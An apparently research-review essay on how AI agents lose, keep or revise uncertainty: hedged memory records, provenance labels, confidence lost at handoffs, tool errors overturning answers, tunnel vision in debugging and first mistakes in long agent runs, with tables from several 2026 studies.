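The test's design sets the figure of 0.81, which is the share of requests that an administrator could make but Alice, with her real clearance, could not. A model that scores 0.81 has granted every one of them. The drops below that figure are the informative results, and they depend heavily on the wording. "Probably" stopped both Claude models completely, while "reportedly" made no difference to four of the five models.

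The models' written explanations suggest that they ignored "reportedly" for different reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not mention the doubt in any of the 19 grants that Kwon examined for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 and granted the request anyway. A hedge can therefore appear in an agent's reasoning without affecting its actions. Kyburg's rule would also have required the models to compare the doubt with the harm a wrong grant could cause.

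More capable models may be less prone to this. Across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly", GPT-5.4 made wrong grants at an average rate of 0.05, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for the five models in the table. However, GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 0.41.

### Labels, warnings and a second source

A developer might leave the stored sentence alone and attach a warning to it. Kwon tried a label marking the record as unverified, and a stronger instruction not to trust it and to escalate any decision that depended on it. To check for downsides, Kwon also tested both warnings on correct records.

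| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, "unverified" | Wrong grants, "do not trust" | Correct record escalated, "unverified" | Correct record escalated, "do not trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
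| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The "unverified" label had no effect on wrong grants by two models and little effect on those by a third. It made the Claude models more careful, but they also escalated many requests they could have decided correctly. The stronger instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agents stopped deciding anything.

An agent that has only one source and is told not to trust it has no basis for a decision, so escalating is the right response, though Kwon calls it abdication. The fault lies in giving the agent only one source. When Kwon added a reliable staff directory, all three models tested decided every request correctly without escalating, even when the record in memory was wrong. The directory was correct by design, so the agents could have decided correctly without using their memory at all. The test does not cover the more common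 problem, in which both sources are fallible.

The label failed even though "recorded but never verified" had worked so well. Kwon explains that a model can easily ignore a label attached to a confident sentence, whereas a tentative sentence has the doubt built in. But small differences in wording may matter just as much. In a companion task about approving expenses, GPT-4o mini approved nothing over budget when its memory described the available sum as recorded but never reconciled, yet it ignored a longer label that made nearly the same point.

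Kwon also instructed the model to keep any hedge or attribution when writing the records. On hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 0.45 to 0.10 and escalations rose from 0.35 to 0.70. Records of confident statements stayed usable. This worked better than either warning, though the result comes from a prompt and not a complete memory system.

All these scenarios are small and artificial. The models gave fixed answers to requests that Kwon wrote, so the rates are exact for those requests but do not estimate how often real agents make such mistakes.

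### The same loss in newer systems

Two later studies used more recent models and more varied conversations. One of them, *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026), looked at plans, such as a user who is thinking of moving to Seattle. In 147 conversations, it asked two memory products, mem0 and Graphiti, both using GPT-5.5, about the user's current situation before the outcome was known. Of the plans that never came true, mem0 presented 35 per cent as current fact and Graphiti 27 per cent.

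Sharma and colleagues then built their own system to compare two ways of extracting facts. One extractor recorded values literally, and it stored 87.5 per cent of an easier set of 40 such plans as current facts. The other recorded plans as plans and stored only 2.5 per cent of the same set as current facts. Shortening a conversation therefore need not cause this loss.

Their remedy is a gate in front of the memory store. A model classifies each statement, holds speculation outside the store and moves it in only when the user confirms it. This eliminated the error on the easier set and left it at 3 to 6 per cent on the harder one. But many realistic plans matched none of the categories in the user's profile and never reached the gate.

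A gate that holds back a remark until someone confirms it also suits plans better than uncertain claims about the present. If the agent held back the remark about the Leeds tills, a run that had to read today's file would find no warning that the format might have changed, even though the remark, while weak evidence, was enough to justify checking.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how a claim's source gets lost. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from somewhere else, such as an assistant suggestion that the user never accepted. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories.

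In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some claims with more authority than their source gave them. A suggestion, for example, might be stored as the user's decision. Averaged over all combinations, this happened to 17.8 per cent of the claims that did not come from the user. The models left out 74 per cent and kept only 8.2 per cent with their status intact. A low error rate can be misleading when a model stores few claims. GPT-5.5 upgraded only about 5 per cent of these claims, but it stored only 11 per cent of them, so nearly half of those it stored had been upgraded.

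When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, the share of upgraded claims rose to 56 per cent. When they also asked for the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement by the user, the share fell to 10 per cent, and the models kept almost as many claims.

They also gave agents ready-made records and measured how often each agent took the action that the claim suggested.

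| What the agent saw | Acted without the user's authority | Acted with the user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim and a label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in words and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents given only the claim acted about equally often in both cases because they could not tell the cases apart. The general warning halved both rates, much as Kwon's "do not trust" instruction suppressed good decisions along with bad ones.

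The labels worked far better than Kwon's "unverified". They specified what the agent was allowed to do with a claim, whereas "unverified" leaves the agent to work out what follows from the doubt. The models were also newer, so the two studies do not show whether the type of label or the choice of model mattered more. A claim's authority is also separate from its probability, because a true report about what the user wants is still not an instruction from the user.

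### Formats that keep a claim's standing

A label marking a claim as uncertain can help only if it is still there when the agent needs it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests agents after a summary has replaced their history. Its case studies suggest that an agent's progress can depend on whether the summary keeps unresolved hypotheses and unfinished checks as well as the facts.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which ways of writing a claim's standing survive compression. The hypothesis was that a model removes what looks like phrasing and keeps what looks like content. A labelled field should then survive better than a remark in brackets. For the Leeds claim, the two forms would be:

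- Leeds uses the new tills (per the store manager; not confirmed)
- CLAIM: Leeds uses the new tills / SOURCE: store manager / CERTAINTY: not confirmed

Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms, mixed each with seven unrelated notes and had a model compress all eight notes to a total of 25 or 12 words. A model given only the compressed text then judged whether the claim was stated as an established fact, stated with a qualification or missing.

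| Test | Qualified, labelled field | Qualified, brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

The outcome matched the hypothesis. For the last row, Kwon published the new claims, the prediction and the rule for judging it before the run, so the advantage is unlikely to have come from choosing convenient examples.

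The proposed reason did not hold up as well. Kwon tested more versions, varying the labels, brackets, wording and length more or less separately. Labels helped both models, by 10 and 13 percentage points, and extra length helped neither. Giving the remark's source and status in full sentences ("This came from the store manager. It is not confirmed.") helped Haiku by 12.5 points but barely helped Sonnet. No single mechanism explains both results. A version in full sentences also did about as well overall as the labelled fields, with no detectable difference on either model.

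Even with labels, most claims in the Haiku tests lost their qualification or disappeared. Under the 25-word limit, Haiku kept the qualification in 44 per cent of cases, stored the claim as a bare fact in 11 per cent and dropped it in 45 per cent. With brackets, the share stored as bare facts rose to 28 per cent. The difference in bare facts is probably the more important one for an agent, because an agent can still look again when a claim is missing.

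The labelled form did worst when sources disagreed. If the manager says Leeds has switched and the shop's staff say it has not, both have to fit into one phrase in the single SOURCE field. A format with room for several sources might solve this, but Kwon did not test one.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Both models and the model that judged them come from one company, and the advantage was small when the word limits were looser. In a first version with only ten claims, some models appeared to show no effect, and Kwon withdrew nine claims during the work. Labelled fields also beat brackets overall in a rule-based check, but the check could not confirm the labels' separate contribution because it does not recognise them as hedges.

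### Doubt that never reaches the text

In the examples so far, the doubt was stated at some point. Often, though, the agent passes on its choice in a form that can't express doubt. For example, the command that reads the Leeds file requires a format, and the agent can enter the new format but can't mark it as only probable.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this loss in general terms in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. Before an agent acts, it may favour several options to different degrees, but it passes only the option it selects to the next step. The paper compares two agents choosing among three search queries.

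| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Both agents send query 1, so the search tool and any later step that sees only the query receive the same text.

Shi and colleagues use entropy to measure the uncertainty that the handoff removes. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Before the handoff, it is about 0.33 bits for the confident choice and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. After the handoff, it is zero for both because only one query remains.

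A later step can still estimate how risky the query is. But if it has only the query to go on, its estimate must be the same in both cases, however good the estimator is, because the handoff has removed the difference between them. As *LProp* (2026) also notes, an agent may therefore skip a check it would otherwise have made.

This argument is valid, but it applies strictly only when the handoff passes on nothing else. A later step may find the alternatives in the earlier reasoning if it can read it. If it still has the original question, it can also rerun the model's choice several times. The resulting queries would differ if the choice was a near-tie and would usually match if the model was confident. The loss becomes permanent when the agent has also discarded the evidence behind the choice, as it does when it replaces a conversation with a short record.

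To find out which signals preserve the doubt, Shi and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer questions by searching the web. They sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the model as uncertain when the answers varied widely in meaning. They tested how well a later component could identify the uncertain cases from different kinds of handoff. They scored each kind by the chance that the component would rank an uncertain case above a certain one, so guessing gives 0.5.

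| Passed on with the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 |
| A single number for uncertainty | 0.667 |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
| Part of the model's internal state | 0.874 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a single number loses too much information, and they favour methods that pass on internal states. However, the low score in their experiment shows only that the particular number they used was a poor one, not that numbers are inadequate in general. They defined uncertainty by how much the 20 answers varied, which is itself a number, and passing it on would have identified nearly every uncertain case. For an agent that can exchange only text with its tools and memory, even the description in words clearly improved on the answer alone.

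## Whether agents revise a conclusion when the evidence turns against it

A record of doubt helps only if the agent reconsiders a conclusion when a later result conflicts with it. Suppose the retailer's agent has accepted that the Leeds shop uses the new tills, and then opens a Leeds file whose column headings belong to the old format. It could drop the assumption, or treat the headings as a glitch and carry on. The right choice depends on how reliable the note and the file are. Researchers have found that agents sometimes keep a conclusion too long and sometimes give it up too soon.

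### One false result in an honest run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an experiment using runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each of these runs, the experimenters took one tool result that the answer depended on, replaced it with a faulty one and let the agent continue from there. They left all later tool results unaltered.

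The experiment covered 3,175 runs, with three models and six kinds of fault. Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5 per cent of the runs judged. In 54.8 per cent they did so without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, and in about 33 per cent they also pointed out the fault. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B 71 to 78 per cent. Agents often noticed a result that was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice one that was fluent and wrong.

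The planted result probably caused most of the failures, because answers to HotpotQA questions vary little between attempts. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 of these questions ten times each. The model was right every time on 64 of them and wrong every time on 23. An agent that had been right once would probably have been right again without the planted result.

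The silent recoveries, in which the agent answers correctly without mentioning the bad evidence, are harder to interpret. The agent may have read an accurate result later and dropped the false one, which would be a revision. Or the model may have learned the answer from Wikipedia during training and never needed the tool.

A closed-book test, in which the model gets the same question without the tools, can help to show how much of its success comes from the evidence rather than from memory or guessing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, ran one on software bugs. For 66 bug reports that did not name the faulty code, a model found 21.1 per cent of the faulty functions from the report alone and 46.7 per cent when it could read the code. Memory or good guessing therefore accounted for some of its success, but reading the code more than doubled the share it found. A model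 probably knows far more about the subjects of Wikipedia articles than about these bugs, but it cannot have learned in training whether Tuesday's sales file is damaged. The figure of 87.5 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent that investigates a company's private data.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found agents less resilient on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail in various ways and the agent has to find another route. When a tool returned something plausible but wrong, the recovery rate fell by around 37 per cent, which they attribute to excessive trust in the output. An earlier paper, *Tools Fail* (2024), explains that a badly formed request usually produces an error message but a broken tool usually doesn't, so the agent has to detect the fault from the content alone. Some of ToolMaze's faults are also permanent, whereas in the HotpotQA experiment an agent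 that searched again got a genuine result.

A silent recovery can still cause trouble later because the false result stays in the context and isn't marked as false. If the agent saves its notes, another run may retrieve it.

### Tools that overturn correct answers

Sometimes an agent has the right answer before it consults a tool, then abandons it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, describe a model that was asked how many ways there are to choose 82 things from 85. It gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which accepted both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. It then ran a Python program, which confirmed both. The model still switched to an option that listed only the number, saying that a single number was more direct, and gave that option a probability of 0.99.

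To see how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer before and after using Python or Wikipedia. They also estimated how strongly the tool's output supported that answer. The table shows their results for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| | Cases | Average change in probability of correct answer | Right answer turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool support at least as strong as initial confidence | 70,591 | +22.7 points | 0.5% |
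| Initial confidence stronger | 13,756 | −11.3 points | 15.2% |

Across all cases, the tools raised the probability of the correct answer by about 17 percentage points. About 85 per cent of the harmful switches came from the second row, which contains 16 per cent of the cases.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that starts nearly certain of the right answer has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. To test for this effect, Zhao and colleagues kept each case's initial confidence and shuffled the observed changes randomly among the cases. In the second row, the probability of the correct answer fell from above one half to below it in 15.3 per cent of the real cases and 6.1 per cent of the shuffled ones. When they shuffled only among questions from the same benchmark and of similar difficulty, the figure was 10.2 per cent. Confident starts on hard questions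 could therefore account for only about two thirds of these reversals.

Zhao and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model of revision. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If η is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer, ν is the log-odds that the tool's output supports, and λ is the weight given to the tool, then

new log-odds = η + λ(ν − η).

For example, if the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the tool assigns it 0.6, and each gets half the weight, the combined probability is about 0.79. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the tool's expected log-odds are no higher than the model's own, the best weight for the tool is zero. An agent cannot apply this rule directly because it does not know which answer is correct.

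The formula also treats the tool as a second opinion to average with the first. If the tool supplies independent evidence, Bayes' theorem gives a different result. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of one of two possible answers, and the tool is right 60 per cent of the time. If the tool agrees, the agent should become 93 per cent sure. If it disagrees, the agent should still be 86 per cent sure. Under either approach, one weak tool result should not change the agent's answer. But by Bayes' theorem, six independent disagreements should change it. An agent that gives the tool zero weight every time will never change its answer. To take account of repeated disagreements, an agent must record each small loss of confidence.

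The models' revisions also depended on how the evidence was presented. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues from cases in which tool use had overturned a confident, correct answer, and put each clue into several new prompts with the tools switched off. On average across three models, the answer flipped in 49.8 per cent of cases when the prompt presented the clue as tool output, 44.1 per cent when it presented the clue as background context and 69.2 per cent when it called for reflection. Presenting the clue as tool output with a warning against giving it too much authority cut the rate to 19.1 per cent. All the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary clues, because these clues had already misled a model. The differences between the prompts are more informative, because the clue was the same in each.

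The models also made the opposite mistake. Reviewers read 240 wrong answers given after tool use. In the largest group, 34.6 per cent, the model had taken in contradictory evidence and still gave its wrong answer. In another 24.6 per cent, it had treated irrelevant evidence as support.

### A detector that outweighs the picture

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in an agent that answers questions about images. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, can call tools that read text, detect objects or crop the picture. Liu and colleagues made it choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9 per cent. The other calls had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right, though some may have helped later.

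A sample of tool calls whose output another model could check against the image included 309 in which the tool was wrong and the agent had the right answer beforehand. The agent gave up that answer in 43 of them, or 13.9 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of automatic checking disagreed on 35 per cent of the sample. If it is accurate, the agent usually kept its right answer when the tool was wrong.

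The agent resisted much less when the tool contradicted it outright. In another test, Liu and colleagues chose objects that were certainly in the picture and inserted a made-up detector report. The agent's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993 when the report listed it as present and 0.142 when the report listed it as absent. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the lower figure to only 0.461.

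Such a collapse would be reasonable if the detector were good enough. If we treat the averages as a single typical case, the odds after the two reports differ by a factor of about 860. If the detector also errs equally often in both directions, that factor should equal ((1 − e) / e)², where e is its error rate. This gives an e of about 0.03, so the agent was responding as if the detector were right about 97 per cent of the time. In the sample of real calls, at least 309 of the 802 checkable outputs (39 per cent) were wrong. Those calls involved other tools and images, and the checking was unreliable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the agent relied on its tools far more than their accuracy justified.

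### Evidence that the agent never looks for

In all these experiments, the agent received the conflicting evidence. During an investigation, however, the agent chooses what to read next, and an early conclusion can keep it from reading anything that would contradict that conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. Their benchmark contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent reads an incident report and the source code and has to identify the lines of code responsible. One bug came from ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The fault was in a file in the "server" directory, but the report focused on problems with the quorum, the set of servers that must agree. Agents often searched only a subdirectory called "quorum", where a keyword search could not find the right file, and they reached a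 coherent but wrong diagnosis.

In both the successful and the failed runs on another ZooKeeper bug, agents opened the log that contained the decisive error. In the successful runs they searched it for "Exception", while in the failed runs they read particular line numbers or searched for messages about leader elections among the servers, and found only errors that did not matter. An agent that has missed the decisive error in this way needs a reason to search more widely. Telling it to take contrary evidence more seriously would not help, because it has not seen that evidence.

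Jiang and colleagues examined 124 runs to measure how often agents moved on from their starting point. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if the files in the agent's final diagnosis were not among the first two source files it opened. This happened in 26 runs (21 per cent), including 9 of the 80 successful ones. These counts imply the following breakdown.

| Final diagnosis | Successful runs | Unsuccessful runs |
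|---|---|---|
| Includes one of the first two files | 71 | 27 |
| Only files opened later | 9 | 17 |

Agents that stayed with an early file succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those that moved on. Agents are more likely to move on when the bug is hard, so the gap doesn't show that moving on is a mistake. It does show that staying is often correct, and that the low rate of late recovery is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. Only the 27 failed runs that stayed could be cases of tunnel vision, and in some of those the agent may have had the right file but picked the wrong lines. The counts also mostly describe older models, since 103 of the 124 runs used OpenCode, a coding tool that Jiang and colleagues paired with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

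Newer models are better at finding faults when the bug report gives little detail. Among reports without a stack trace (the list of functions that were running when a program failed), GPT-5.2-Codex found 82.8 per cent of the faulty code blocks if the report named the faulty function and 44.9 per cent if it named neither the function nor the file. GPT-6 Astra found 94.8 and 65.6 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 38 percentage points to 29. Tunnel vision may cause part of the remaining gap, but a vague report would also make the search harder for an agent without it.

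### Measuring when an agent has settled

Mehta and Datta looked for signs of early settling inside the model. While a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. For Llama-3.1-70B the list has 8,192 entries. Mehta and Datta ran each HotpotQA question ten times, recorded the hidden state at the end of step 4 in each run and compared every pair of runs by cosine similarity,

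cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the average over them is the score for that question. A high score means that the runs have arrived at nearly the same internal state by step 4.

The number of steps varied less between runs on questions with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.35. It varied about a quarter as much in the top 25% of questions by score as in the bottom 25%. The correlation was −0.36 for Phi-3 and as strong as −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B. On StrategyQA, another set of questions, it reached −0.83 for Llama.

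But the hidden states may be similar only because the runs retrieved the same articles, which would probably also make the runs continue in similar ways. Overlap in retrieved text predicted uniform runs better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the hidden states added no detectable predictive value. On the hard questions, the correlation was almost zero even before they controlled for it.

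The score also does not distinguish good conclusions from bad ones. It averaged 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for questions on which it consistently gave the same wrong answer, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Mehta and Datta use "premature commitment" only for settling on a conclusion in a way that prevents a useful revision. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect this, because it compares separate runs at one moment and does not track whether the model ignores contrary evidence within a single run.

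The researchers also tried to cause commitment by telling the agent after step 3 to commit to a strategy. Runs then varied 28 per cent less than with filler text of the same length. They varied 15 per cent less than with no added text, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the instruction, 90.2 with the filler and 92.3 with neither. The instruction may have made the agent more consistent, but it did not make it more accurate, so closer agreement between repeated runs may not mean that an answer is safer to rely on.

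### Answers given before the user has finished

An early assumption does the most damage when the facts arrive in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test questions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which would take three hours. The last fragment adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

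Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when a question was given in fragments over a conversation than when it was given all at once. Presenting the same fragments together as a list brought the score back to about 95 per cent of the original, so the rewording does not explain the drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even when the question was split into only two fragments, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. Scores fell even though the models could make several attempts, and on most tasks a single correct attempt ended the conversation as a success.

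Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times. A model's best attempts were only 16 per cent worse than when it was given the whole question at once, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. They attribute this to models filling in missing details with assumptions, offering a full solution too early and then relying on it when new facts arrive.

Two remedies help test that explanation. The user repeated every fragment in a final message in one, and all the earlier fragments at every turn in the other. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

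| How the model got the question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All fragments in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One per turn, earlier ones repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the fourth row than in the second, even though the final message in the fourth row contains everything the model gets in the second. The main difference is that in the fourth row, the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, is still in context. The lower score is consistent with the model relying on those answers, but self-conditioning, in which a model continues a record full of mistakes by making more of them, would also produce it.

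These models date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may cope better with fragments, but they still depend to some extent on early attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its staff's own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an October round with an average of 65 per cent. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would make it hard for an agent to improve a draft by reviewing it. These observations come from graded work, not an experiment, so they don't establish that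 the models rejected evidence against their first attempts. A model may have kept its first attempt because it judged a second unnecessary.

### Whether the agent still has the right information

An agent that persists with a false assumption may no longer have the right information, or it may have that information and fail to act on it. More evidence would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Zhang and colleagues' work on snowballing showed that a model can defend a false claim in one session and reject it in another.

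Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a maze. At each step, the model gpt-oss-20b saw a text map of a nine-by-nine grid, reasoned in writing and moved one cell. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. To estimate what the model took to be true, Okcu and colleagues asked it questions about the map and trained probes to read its position and the state of the key and door from its activations.

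They define the belief-action gap as the value that the agent loses by not taking the best action available to it, given its own estimated beliefs. If q is the estimated belief about the current state and g(s, a) is the value the agent places on the state that action a leads to from state s, the gap for the chosen action a* is

R = maxₐ E_q[g(s, a)] − E_q[g(s, a*)].

A gap of zero means the agent did the best it could given its beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong. Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. However, the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning than before it, so the improvement did not come from a more accurate internal representation of the map.

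Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's values from its moves, and the size of the gap depends on those values. Their value model predicted 45 per cent of new moves correctly after reasoning, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

The direct questions give clearer evidence. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. To see whether this was part of a pattern, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move and asked six questions about the current state. They found 161 points at which its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of them all six answers stayed correct. Across all 682 changes of preference, only 14 came with any answer switching between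 correct and incorrect. The model's preferred move therefore usually changed without the model correcting or losing any of the facts it was asked about.

It also settled early, changing its preferred move six times on average and then keeping the same one from about the middle of the reasoning onward. In nearly every case where a decision also appeared in the text, the preference had stabilised first, typically more than 500 tokens (fragments of text) earlier.

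The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the preference in under 10 per cent. Editing the activations to push the model towards a particular move worked only 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than a random edit of the same size. A sentence in the context can therefore redirect an agent even when it has all the facts, and a false working assumption would do harm in the same way.

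The maze experiment does not quite reproduce that situation, because the model saw the full map at every step and none of its earlier moves, so it never had to weigh an old conclusion against new evidence. The experiment did not test whether the inserted sentence also changed what the model reported about the map.

A developer could run a similar check on the sales agent. If the agent keeps reimporting the file, the developer can give the import log to the same model in a new session and ask whether the file is damaged. An answer of "probably not" would mean the model can read the evidence correctly and something in the original run is overriding that reading. The check requires the log itself, not a summary that calls the file damaged.

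## First mistakes in 2,518 agent runs

Planting a false result in a run can show how an agent goes wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary runs. To find that out, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) read the records of 2,518 runs from three domains and marked where each one first went wrong, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.

| Domain | Benchmark and task | Runs | Average steps |
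|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench: fixing reported faults in real programs | 565 | 28 |
| Computer use | TerminalBench: completing tasks by typing commands | 1,851 | 33 |
| Science | BixBench: analysing biological data | 102 | 10 |

The longest runs had 200 steps. The agents in the two larger domains used five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better than these results suggest.

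### What counted as a mistake

Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the response from the environment. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to something that changed the state of the task, and did not merely read a file or a log.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without the benefit of hindsight.
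- The decision led away from a solution.

They word the last condition more strictly, saying that the mistake must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. They can't mean this literally, because they also count runs in which a later step makes up for the mistake. They call it recovery when an agent solves the task after a first mistake.

Suppose the retailer's agent is 80 per cent sure, on good evidence, that the input file is damaged. By this definition, importing a fresh copy is not a mistake, even if the file turns out to be undamaged, but overwriting the only original probably would be.

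Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.77 out of 1 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake occurred in, which is good for a hard task. A third person settled the disagreements. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take expert knowledge.

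In software engineering and computer use, every step also has a label. Rahman and colleagues took these labels from existing collections, then checked and standardised them. One collection came from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which started from the failed test at the end of a run and worked backwards through the decisions that led to it.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted the 6,967 mistakes into types and labeled each one as originating, if the agent made it afresh, or inherited, if it followed from an earlier mistake. For example, concluding without good reason that the file is damaged is an originating fault, and a failed command to repair the file is an inherited one. A second model's originating and inherited labels agreed fairly well with Gemini's (0.64). Agreement was also fairly good on ten broad families of mistake (0.66) but poor on the 88 detailed types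 (0.30), so only the families are reliable enough to use.

### What happened afterwards

Agents made at least one mistake in about 1,100 runs. In 69.5 per cent of these runs they failed to solve the task, in 38.5 per cent their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6 per cent they took new actions or declared the task finished without correcting it. Rahman and colleagues call this combination a "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7 per cent of these runs. If the three were independent, they would occur together more often, in about 19 per cent.

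The domains fail in different ways. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76 per cent of cases but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the runs with a mistake were in computer use, so the overall figure of 69.5 per cent mainly reflects that domain.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A failing test exposes an error in a program even if the agent missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. A command line often gives no such check. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the study did not vary the feedback while keeping the task the same.

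Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In both software engineering and computer use, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that didn't. Pooling the domains makes noticing look harmful, because it was most common in computer use, where recovery was rare. Agents mostly noticed after an error message, and caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

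*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, suggests why noticing an error is not enough to recover from it. Visible signs of error appeared in 74 per cent of the successful runs and 72 per cent of the failed ones. Agents responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92 per cent of the successful runs, but only 37 per cent of the failed ones. In 24 per cent of the failed runs, the agent saw that something was wrong but then mostly tried to repair the wrong thing, typically for another 21 steps, without reopening the conclusion that caused the trouble. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced what they counted as a response.

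### How long a streak of errors lasts

Wrong steps tend to come together.

| | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Let q be the chance that a step is wrong when the previous one was wrong. If nothing else about the past mattered, a streak would last exactly k steps with probability qᵏ⁻¹(1 − q), and its average length would be 1/(1 − q). That gives

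1 / (1 − 0.404) ≈ 1.7 steps in software engineering and

1 / (1 − 0.581) ≈ 2.4 steps in computer use.

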